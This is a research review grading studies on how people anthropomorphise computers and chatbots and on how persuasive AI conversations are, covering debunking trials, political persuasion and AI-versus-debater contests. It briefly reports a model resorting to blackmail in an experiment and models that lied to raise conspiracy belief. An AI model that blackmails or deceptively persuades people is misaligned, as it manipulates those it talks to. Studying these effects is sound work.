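The averages also don't fit the idea that people simply stopped being polite. That should have lowered ratings on the teaching computer to the honest level, but they stayed about the same, at 5.7 compared with 5.6, while ratings on the other computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. The ten students who used the other computer in the 1990s may have happened to be a critical group. Heyselaar suggests that people now assume all computers share data and so were polite on both. Neither explanation has been tested, and comparing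 raw scores across thirty years and two countries is risky.

Overestimation seems the more likely explanation, because it assumes only that the effect shrank on replication, as large effects from small samples usually do. It is also possible that the effect was small to begin with and has since faded. The published claim is that people are automatically and markedly kinder in rating a computer when that same computer asks for the rating. That claim is graded as contradicted, although the grade rests on one direct replication. The broader theory, which also draws on experiments about flattery, teamwork and gendered voices, is unconfirmed. Heyselaar calls for direct replications of those experiments as well.

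### Does the theory hold for chatbots?

The replication's null result with a desktop computer weakens the argument that people must respond socially to chatbots because they did so even to a plain grey screen. It doesn't show that people treat chatbots as mere tools. The 1990s program displayed fixed text and avoided the word "I", while a modern chatbot responds to what the user has just said and can express sympathy. Someone could easily be considerate towards a chatbot after being indifferent to the older program.

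CASA makes no exact prediction here. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, point out that the theory applies only when a machine shows "enough" social cues and seems to be the source of its messages rather than a channel for someone else's. Nobody has defined "enough", so a defender can always blame a null result on too few cues. Defenders can also count results in unexpected directions as support. In Johnson and Gardner's 2007 experiment, experienced users teamed with a computer rated its information lower than other experienced users did. The researchers interpreted this as a social response too, since people can be especially hard on a disappointing member of their own group.

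Gambino and colleagues revise the theory, arguing that people have also learned separate habits for dealing with machines and may apply these as mindlessly as the ones they learned with people. Someone who barks orders at a voice assistant may be following such a habit, and wouldn't necessarily speak that way to a waiter. The revision seems more plausible than the original theory for people who grew up with talking devices.

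Adding social cues has not reliably increased social responses. In 2003, Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger reported three studies, each with more than 1,000 people, that added cues such as pictures or voices to web and telephone surveys. If these cues had made respondents feel that someone was present, respondents should have presented themselves more favourably. The researchers found only one significant effect, and it was very small.

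The evidence is somewhat better for what people say about a chatbot. In 2019 Liebrecht and Van der Weegen tested a personal, informal writing style, called "conversational human voice", in a company's chatbot. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated the study, updated for newer technology. The style again gave people a stronger sense of being with someone, and through that a better opinion of the brand. The effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. The finding that a humanlike style strengthens the sense of being with someone is provisional.

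People can also come to see a machine as more humanlike without treating it more considerately. In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) lent 32 people a small toy-like robot called Cozmo for three days. Before and after, participants chose from sets of three objects, such as two blue pens and a black one, and were told that Cozmo would choose next. Taking a blue pen was considerate because it left Cozmo a choice of colours. After three days, participants saw Cozmo as more humanlike but were no more considerate towards it. The sample was small, there was no comparison group without the robot, and a robot may have no use for a pen. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that users who describe a chatbot in human terms will also treat it like a person.

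### The three-factor theory

CASA is meant to apply to everyone, but people differ in how readily they talk about a car or a computer as if it had a mind. In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo identify three causes of these differences.

The first is how easily knowledge about people comes to mind and how well it seems to fit. Everyone knows more about being human than about being anything else, so when an unfamiliar thing acts, human motives are the easiest explanation to think of, especially if the thing is a chatbot that writes "I'd love to help."

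People also anthropomorphize things because they want to understand and predict them. Someone whose computer crashes at random may say that it "hates" her, because a motive would help explain the crashes and suggest what might happen next. Psychologists call this effectance motivation, a term that Waytz's chapter *making meaning by seeing human* traces to a 1959 paper by White on the desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings. The theory predicts that people anthropomorphize more when a thing is unpredictable or when they have a strong need for control.

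Finally, people want company. Those who lack it may look for a substitute in a pet, a god or a gadget, which is better company if it seems to have a mind. This factor has most influenced discussions of companion chatbots, because it implies that lonelier users will see the chatbot as more human.

### Loneliness

In *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), Epley, Akalis and colleagues reported three studies of gadgets, gods and pets. In the first, people who were lonelier in general attributed more human qualities to gadgets. In the other two, participants who were briefly made to feel lonely also anthropomorphised more or believed more strongly in supernatural beings.

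Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci repeated the first result online with 178 people in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, published in 2016. Some participants first spent a few minutes picturing and writing about someone they trusted, while others did the same for an acquaintance. Participants then read about four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the bedside table to make its owner get up, and rated qualities such as whether it had free will. Lonelier people gave more humanlike ratings, but people who had thought about someone they trusted anthropomorphised the gadgets less than those who had thought about an acquaintance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, anxiety about close relationships predicted the ratings better than loneliness did, so loneliness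 may not have been the most important trait.

The most rigorous test of whether loneliness is linked to anthropomorphism is a Registered Report. Chambers (2022) recorded the acceptance of its plan in *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* before any data existed. For *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) surveyed 885 Americans about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, enough people for about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.09. They found "weak-to-no" support for the link.

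They did find that people anthropomorphised gadgets more when the gadgets seemed harder to control. This fits the second factor, the wish to understand and predict, but it is only a correlation, so the claim that unpredictability causes anthropomorphism remains unconfirmed.

*Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750* describes a serious measurement problem in the survey. Many answers were at the very bottom of the scale, and the ratings correlated only weakly with one another. If nearly everyone says that an alarm clock has no free will, lonely people's answers can hardly differ from the rest. The survey's authors concluded that researchers should validate their measures before using them.

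Using newer gadgets might have helped, but it would have given critics a different reason to dismiss a null result. The reviewer John Protzko calls this a trap in the reviews published with Chambers (2024), *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*. If a replication uses the old gadgets, critics can say that times have changed, and if it uses new ones, they can say it is not a true replication.

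Xiao and colleagues repeated only the correlational part of the 2008 research and did not try to make anyone feel lonely. Experiments that change people's sense of connection have had conflicting results. Hedrih's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (2023) describes three studies in China by Dang and Liu. In the first, 299 adults recalled times when they had felt connected to others, recalled times when they had felt disconnected, or served as a control group. All then watched a man knock over a robot and rated its capacity to think, feel pain and have free will. People who had recalled feeling connected rated the robot as most humanlike. Those who had recalled feeling disconnected did not differ from the control group, although the three-factor theory predicts that they would anthropomorphise most.

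Dang and Liu argue that feeling accepted makes people more interested in social contact generally, including contact with robots, while Bartz and colleagues argue that it reduces the need for substitutes. Both explanations are reasonable, but they predict opposite results from very similar exercises. The studies took place in different countries and had people rate different objects, and none of Dang and Liu's participants met a real robot. These details may explain the disagreement, but until it is resolved, the claim that loneliness makes people anthropomorphise is unconfirmed.

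The correlation between loneliness and anthropomorphism is also unconfirmed. A Registered Report with 885 people did not find it, which would normally justify a grade of "contradicted". But a measure in that study barely varied, which weakens the test much as a failed manipulation would, so the grade has to depend on the earlier, weaker studies.

Technology researchers are still studying the idea. Christoforakos and Diefenbach (2022), in *Technology as a social companion*, examined social needs as a possible source of anthropomorphism, and Guingrich and Graziano's trial includes a hypothesis about loneliness. The idea may well be true of chatbots. People have much more reason to disagree about whether a chatbot understands them than about whether an alarm clock has free will, so answers are less likely to cluster at the bottom of the scale. But the 2008 studies covered gadgets, gods and pets,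 so a claim in a paper or bill that lonely users are especially prone to humanise AI needs evidence from people using chatbots.

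## Experiments on humanlike wording, labels and bodies

Researchers can also study anthropomorphism by changing how human an AI seems and measuring how people respond. They have varied the language of articles about AI, the AI's own manner, who they say wrote a message, and whether the AI has a body. These experiments test separate claims. For example, it could be harmless for a newspaper to write that an AI "thinks" but harmful for a chatbot to write "I care about you."

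### Wording in articles about AI

Critics worry that phrases such as "the AI decided" lead readers to overestimate the technology. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 people in the United States who had no background in computer science. Most participants read three articles, seven or eight pages in all, about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what people see on sites such as Netflix). The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

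Before and after reading, participants answered questions that gave 13 measures of their views. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether it is good for society.

The wording made almost no difference. On the five-point question about society, views became 0.13 points more positive after either version of the language-model articles. For recommendation systems, the change was 0.10 points after the humanlike version and 0.05 after the plain one.

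A small, non-significant difference can mean that there is no effect or that there are too few data to tell. To separate these possibilities, Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

*Bayes factor for no effect* = (probability of the data if wording has no effect) / (probability of the data if wording has some effect)

A Bayes factor of 8 means that the data are eight times as likely if wording has no effect as they are if it has one. Hou and colleagues treated values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. When they combined the data for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect, with Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

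These counts depend on the effect size assumed in the analysis. Hou and colleagues assumed that effects would typically be about an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point question. When they halved that figure, the number of measures on which the evidence favoured no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The evidence did not switch to favouring an effect on any measure. The experiment is therefore good evidence against moderate effects but weak evidence against very small ones.

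Hou and colleagues also tested whether reading in one sitting could change people's views at all. They gave another 97 participants articles about the dangers of AI, including one about an experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail. These participants' ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also became less confident in safety testing. The analysis only compared their answers before and after reading, but the other four groups provide a rough control. Those groups' views of AI's effect on society became slightly more positive, so answering the question twice doesn't explain the fall.

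The alarming articles may also have led people to use more humanlike language themselves. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and those who read the alarming articles used more humanlike phrases afterward. The paper calls this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor of 2.7 is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

Two earlier experiments also found little effect of wording. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people eight pairs of imaginary AI products. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had a humanlike description and the other had a plain one. Asked which product they would trust more for their own use, participants chose the one with the humanlike description 51% of the time, a difference from 50% that could easily be due to chance.

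Preferences did vary by product. Recommendation systems and personal assistants tended to do better with humanlike descriptions in both studies, even though the second study used a different type of humanlike language. But the paper reports dozens of comparisons, and a few would reach significance by chance. The task was also not very sensitive to wording, because the two products in each pair did different things. For example, one participant preferred a self-driving vehicle that carried goods to one that carried people, a preference unrelated to the wording of the descriptions.

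*The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judged scenarios about AI in cars. The two groups assigned similar blame when things went wrong and were about equally confident about using the technology. They differed significantly on two of eight further questions about their attitudes to it, with people who had read about "trustworthy" AI more likely to agree that it would be easy to learn to use and that it cares about people's well-being. Only the difference on well-being remains significant after correcting for the number of questions, and it may just reflect the wording of the guidelines, which said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms.

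The finding that humanlike wording has little or no immediate effect on readers' views of AI is provisional, because Hou and colleagues ran the only large experiment on those views and don't mention preregistration. The claim that such wording distorts public opinion is unconfirmed, but it could still be true of wording that people encounter for years. Nearly 90% of the participants had already used a chatbot, so changing a few verbs may have done little to alter their existing views.

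### The AI's own name, voice and manner

An AI that presents itself as human might have more influence than an article that describes it that way. The best-known experiment on this is *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014). Waytz and Epley had earlier helped develop the three-factor theory. The researchers put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some rode in a self-driving car, and some rode in a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the car most when it had humanlike features, according to questionnaires and behavioural and physiological measures.

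The claim that a name and a voice make people trust a self-driving car more is unconfirmed. The experiment behind it didn't rely only on questionnaires, which is a strength. But the groups had only about 33 people each, so the published effect is probably too large. The humanlike car also combined several features. A voice may reassure passengers because it seems to belong to someone, or just because it tells them what the car is about to do.

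Research on robots has found effects in the same direction. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch that pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses to robots, including trust. The studies averaged fewer than 80 participants each, so the true effect is probably smaller. The pooled effect also combines faces, voices, gestures and names, so it can't be used to tell which of them matters.

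For text chatbots, the average effect appears to be smaller. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that humanlike cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, a broad category that ranges from liking to trust and behaviour. The meta-analysis included unpublished experiments, which should reduce publication bias. The effect varied with the type of cue and the task. Other studies the review cites found that humanlike cues can backfire, for instance by making angry customers angrier.

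These averages make it plausible that humanlike design changes people's reactions to an AI, but they are a poor guide to the effect of any particular feature. A rule against giving chatbots first names, for example, would need support from a large trial of first names. Most of these experiments also involved brief encounters, and weeks of talking to a model designed to form a relationship with the user could have quite different effects.

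### Telling people that the words came from a human or an AI

Label experiments keep the message the same and change only what people believe about its source. This makes them easier to interpret than most research on humanlike design, because a difference between groups can't come from better writing.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used a procedure that psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. In two preregistered studies, 492 students in Germany took turns answering questions with a partner in writing online. The partner's answers were written before the study began, some by six real people and the rest by PaLM 2, a Google language model, playing six invented students. Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine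 pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning greater closeness.

The second study varied the label, and all 334 people in it answered personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship. Those who thought their partner was human gave an average closeness rating of 4.17, compared with 3.72 for those who thought it was an AI, a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. People who thought they were writing to an AI also wrote answers about 8% shorter, which may mean they made less effort.

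An AI label reduced closeness but didn't prevent it. Closeness ratings rose by about one point during the conversation when participants believed they were talking to an AI, and by 1.2 points when they believed they were talking to a human. A notice like those disclosure laws require would therefore probably not stop people from feeling close to a chatbot.

The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which the data don't establish. When all participants believed their partner was human, the AI's answers to personal questions did produce more closeness than the real people's answers (4.48 compared with 3.85). But this advantage was not significantly smaller under the AI label (*p* = 0.155), so the study did not show that it depends on the label. The human answers also came from only six people, who wrote them without seeing their partner's answers.

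Labels have a similar effect on how empathic people find a reply. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues asked people to describe a recent emotional experience and wait a minute for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but half the participants believed that another person had written theirs. Those participants rated the replies as more empathic than the other half did, by 0.34 standard deviations in the first study, which had about 725 participants.

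Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated that study with a newer model as a course project. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) analysed data from 272 people. Replies that seemed to come from a person averaged 9.2 out of 10 for empathy, compared with 8.5 for those that seemed to come from an AI, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The difference was clearest for questions about sharing the participant's feelings and caring about them. It was smaller and not statistically significant for questions about understanding them.

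Zhao's replication has some weaknesses. It excluded 76 of the 348 people recruited, mostly for failing an attention check, and Zhao added one exclusion rule after collecting the data. But that rule removed only eight people, and the sample was large enough to have about 80% power to detect the original effect. The general finding is that people find the same words warmer when they think a human wrote them. The replication and the preregistered result on closeness provide just enough evidence to grade this finding as well supported. The specific effect on closeness is provisional.

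Labels seem to matter much less when the message is an argument. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin et al., 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 955 people talked with an AI that used facts and evidence to argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly founded belief they held. The researchers randomly varied whether participants thought they were talking to an AI tool or a human expert, and whether the AI used a humanlike conversational tone. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, and neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

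A simple comparison of two groups of about 480 people each has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations. The experiment would therefore probably have detected a label effect as large as the one on closeness. It could have missed an effect half that size, so the finding that the label makes little difference to these debunking conversations is provisional.

A likely reason for the contrast is that people use the two kinds of message differently. "I'm so sorry, that must have hurt" is less comforting if nobody means it, but a fact about how a building collapsed is equally relevant whether a person or a machine types it. This fits Zhao's results, in which the label mattered most for sharing feelings and caring.

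No experiment described here tested the explanation directly by varying the label and measuring both closeness and belief in the same conversation. One result comes from German students chatting about friendship and the other from people defending a doubtful belief, so something other than the type of message could explain the difference. The label might also matter for arguments that people can't check, such as "trust me, this investment is safe", because they have little to go on except the speaker.

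### Bodies and voices

Haresamudram and colleagues tested the effects of an assistant's appearance and voice. They recruited 800 people online, and each watched a three-minute video of a travel assistant helping a customer plan a holiday. The assistant was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot. It spoke with a recorded human voice, an advanced synthetic voice, a basic synthetic voice or a human voice edited to sound robotic. So many viewers complained about the edited voice that the researchers left it out of their main analysis, which reduced the sample to 590.

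Otto's body and voice both affected how humanlike it seemed, but the voice mattered more. The human and advanced synthetic voices scored well above the basic one. Surprisingly, the speaker seemed slightly more humanlike than the robot, possibly because a natural voice sounds odd coming from a plastic face. But another study that Haresamudram and colleagues cite found that robots with voices seem more humanlike than voice assistants without a body.

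Neither the body nor the voice significantly changed how much people trusted Otto, although the voice's effect was close to significant for the kind of trust people place in a reliable tool (*p* = 0.051). Otto completed its task in every video and most viewers trusted it a good deal, so there was little room for a humanlike body or voice to raise trust. A body or voice may matter more when a robot makes a mistake. In an earlier experiment described in the paper, people's trust fell after a mistake if the robot couldn't speak, but stayed about the same if it could.

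There is provisional evidence that a more natural voice makes an assistant seem more humanlike. No effect of a robot body on humanlikeness or trust has been confirmed, and the results for humanlikeness conflict. Physical presence might still matter, but an online video can't test it because participants aren't in the room with the robot.

These experiments don't test embodied cognition, the idea that a person's own body shapes their thinking, even though robotics researchers often call a robot with a body "embodied". A person who trusts a humanoid robot is reacting to how the robot looks and sounds. Experiments on robot bodies therefore can't support the failed research on power posing, and its failure isn't evidence against them.

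### What the ratings measure

Nearly all these experiments depend on questionnaires, and the questionnaires differ. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on the ethics of humanlike chatbots. The papers defined anthropomorphism in largely the same way but measured or identified it in very different ways. In the wider literature, some researchers use the word for features of the machine, such as a name, and others for what users believe about it. If an experiment adds a name and reports "more anthropomorphism", that could refer to the name itself or to a change in what users believe.

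Haresamudram and colleagues used the Godspeed questionnaires, a popular set in robotics that covers humanlikeness, animacy, likeability, intelligence and safety. One item asks people to place a machine between "artificial" and "lifelike". In a preliminary test, 216 people used this item to rate the four voices, and the recording of a real man scored as the most lifelike. Such a rating can describe a sound accurately, as it did here, even if the listener doesn't believe the machine has a mind. To find out whether people believe that, researchers have to ask directly, for instance whether the assistant can feel pain or is aware of the conversation.

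Some measures also leave little room for differences because scores are already high. In Zhao's replication, even the replies with an AI label scored 8.5 out of 10 for empathy. Kleinert and colleagues planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could send their partner real money, but dropped it from the analysis because 47% of players sent the maximum. Their study therefore can't show whether the label affected trust as well as closeness.

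Social behaviour towards a chatbot, whether rude or polite, is also an unreliable sign that the user believes it has a mind. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) discusses a study by De Angeli and Brahnam of people's conversations with Jabberwacky, an early chatbot. Users insulted it and made sexual comments far more often and more aggressively than people do with each other, but people rarely talk to a faulty appliance that way either. De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that users knew their words were harmless and treated the chatbot as "not quite an object and yet not quite human".

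Participants can also guess a study's hypothesis, which may affect their answers. Someone told that an AI wrote a message may rate its empathy lower because that seems the sensible answer. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because only one group sees the cue. The problem affects label experiments most, since the label has to be obvious to work. It could also explain part of the change among Hou and colleagues' alarmed readers. It is less of a concern for their main comparison, because each person saw only one version of the articles and had little reason to notice the verbs.

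Measuring behaviour reduces this problem, because people are less likely to adjust what they do to suit the researcher. The shorter answers in Kleinert and colleagues' study are more convincing in this respect than the circles, but that analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. A stronger test would show half of the participants an AI label, let everyone choose whether to continue talking, and count how many come back the next day.

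## Survey experiments on AI persuasion

Most of the evidence that AI changes minds comes from online survey experiments in which people talk openly with a chatbot about one topic. Many are large and preregistered, but they also report large effects from a few minutes of typing, which is a reason to look closely at what the numbers mean.

### The standard design

Most trials work like the earlier example of the downtown charge. One group talks to an AI that argues a case, and a control group talks to an AI about something neutral. The main difference from the example is that participants, who are usually paid survey-takers, rate the statement both before and after the conversation.

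The neutral conversation helps separate the effect of persuasion from other causes of a change in ratings. Suppose a trial admits only people who rate their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Some of them will have picked a high number carelessly, and their second rating will tend to be lower whatever happens in between. This is called regression to the mean. The control group measures this drop together with any effect of chatting to a machine or answering the same question twice.

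Researchers also pay every participant to have the conversation, so these experiments measure how persuasive it is once it happens, but not how often people would choose to have such a conversation.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known trials are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In two experiments, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into a statement for the participant to rate. In the treatment group, the model then received the participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to "very effectively persuade" the person to drop the belief. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

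Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The usually quoted figure of about 20% is the average drop in treated participants' ratings relative to their starting level, not the share of believers who changed their minds. In the first experiment, 27% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

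Participants in the first experiment rated their belief again after ten days and two months, and the average rating had not changed significantly. A difference of 12.7 points remained even when the researchers assumed that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original belief.

Costello and colleagues report these effects as 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, which would normally be suspiciously large. They are this large partly because the trials exclude anyone who starts below 50. This bunches the first ratings together, and dividing by a small spread gives a large effect size. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the comparison with 539 people and found a difference of 13.1 points, or 0.88 standard deviations of the first ratings. In another experiment in the same paper, ratings after the conversation had a standard deviation of 24.6, and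 dividing 13.1 by that figure gives only 0.53. Points on the scale are therefore a better measure here, and a 13-point difference is still large.

Two other trials extended the method to harder cases. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with a language model reduced such beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with an unrelated chat or a fact sheet. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, participants who had been in the conversation group were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about it.

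*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a preregistered trial with 1,224 believers that used a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trial added a group who read only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments. Participants who wanted to please the researchers had good reason to lower their ratings after that message too. The debunking conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points more than a neutral chat and by 9.3 points more than the message alone. A wish to give the expected answer therefore probably explains no more than about 4 of the 13 points.

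There has been little outside analysis of the original work. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) used data from people who had tried the debunking chatbot on a public website. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of the theory they had described, 23% were unchanged and 17% were more certain. Dollman presents this as a replication, but there was no control group, about a third of visitors withheld their data, and those who remained were mostly highly educated Democrats. The analysis shows that the chatbot's effect varies considerably from person to person, but it can't confirm or overturn the trials' findings.

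The AI Trials Observatory, a continuously updated review run by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg, pools the evidence from randomised trials. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that the Observatory's November 2026 release found that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That is about half the size of the first published effects. The difference may not mean that the effect has shrunk, because the trials differ in whom they admit and in which standard deviation they use to scale the results. Measured in points, the later trials by Rabb and Costello found about as much change as the second experiment of 2024.

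The same technique can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie raised belief substantially, and there was no consistent advantage for the truth. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief. The debunking trials are therefore less reassuring than they would be if they showed that people respond to the truth, because they suggest only that people respond to what looks like good evidence.

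### Political views

Political questions are a harder test of persuasion than conspiracy beliefs, which leave more room for change because the facts are usually against them. The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and others. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in its experiments, in which AI models argued for set positions on political issues. A news summary, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, gives the average shift as 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 6.1 for a static written message, which is about two-thirds as much.

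In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues tested AI's effect on voters' choice of candidate in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost, talking with an AI for about six minutes before the 2024 American election moved support for Trump or Harris by nearly four points out of 100. The shift may have been smaller than in the British experiments because most Americans already knew a lot about both candidates. It was still considerably more than strategists expect from a video advertisement.

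Other researchers have found similar effects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Velez and colleagues ended a longer field experiment with a conventional persuasive chat about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chat shifted opinion among 1,406 American voters by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale.

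The same researchers also tested the topic on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants there shifted by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. The Prolific sample differed from the other sample in several ways, including how long participants had been using the chatbot, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. But most persuasion trials recruit from sites like Prolific, and their participants may be easier to persuade than other people.

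The effects on political views also fade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months after their conversations, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, still distinguishable from zero. Effects on belief in conspiracy theories seem to last longer, although the evidence is mixed. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of their effect remained after five weeks, while the 2024 trial found no significant decline after two months.

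In Rabb's study, treated participants' average belief fell from 82 to 67 right after the conversation and was still only 70 five weeks later. The gap between the groups narrowed mainly because the control group's belief had also fallen by then. Without a control group, the effect would have looked far more durable.

Warnings can reduce AI's immediate persuasive effect. Across the experiments in Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), brief AI literacy warnings cut political persuasion by 48%. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference to debunking, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a similar reduction. The plausible range included a loss of 6 points from an effect of about 11, which is roughly half. The political result is provisional,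 and lawmakers should not assume that merely identifying the speaker as an AI would work as well.

### Who ran the trials

These studies are less independent than they look. David Rand co-wrote at least eight of the works cited so far in this section or in the earlier discussion of labels: the 2024 debunking trials, *Just the Facts*, the labelling experiment, the antisemitism trial, the study of promoting conspiracies, the work on warnings, and the *Science* and *Nature* papers. Thomas Costello and Gordon Pennycook co-wrote six of them. Hackenburg, Tappin and Hewitt, who run the Observatory, also worked on the *Science* paper and the 2026 comparison with human experts.

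Colleagues tend to share prompts, recruitment sites and question wording, so a quirk in any of these could affect every trial. Overlap among the researchers doesn't mean the work is bad. Many of the trials are preregistered, and their samples are far larger than those in the research that failed.

There is good evidence that one open conversation with an AI told to persuade will shift people's stated political views, as measured immediately afterwards. Joshua Kalla's two projects, one with Chen and Le and the other with Velez and Nikolovski, come from separate teams. They used their own materials and got the same kind of result. Velez's experiment and Hackenburg's 2026 experiments were preregistered.

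The debunking claim is provisional by the same standard, despite many successes, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand all worked on the preregistered debunking trials described here. One good preregistered trial by a team that includes none of them would raise the grade. The result is more plausible than most provisional findings because separate teams have shown that AI arguments shift other kinds of opinion.

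### AI against human persuaders

There would be less reason to write rules for AI alone if human volunteers could persuade people just as well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) searched for direct comparisons up to May 2025 and found seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. AI and people were therefore about equally persuasive, which doesn't mean that AI failed to persuade.

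The estimates behind that average vary a lot, and about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain these differences by the AI model, the topic and whether the AI could hold a conversation. Their analysis of all three together suggests that conversation makes AI considerably more persuasive. It also implies that models of the GPT-3 generation were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. With 12 estimates and five coefficients, the analysis can fit almost any pattern, as the researchers warn.

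Hackenburg and colleagues then ran the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far, with 18,978 conversations across four preregistered experiments. In three of them, participants discussed a British policy issue by text with either a human or an AI, without being told which. AI was more persuasive than every group of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

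| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

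The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This result largely reconciles the two papers. Seven of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis compared single written messages, so the AI could not overwhelm a partner with quick, detailed replies. Hackenburg's AI only tied under similar conditions. Five of the estimates also came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old models.

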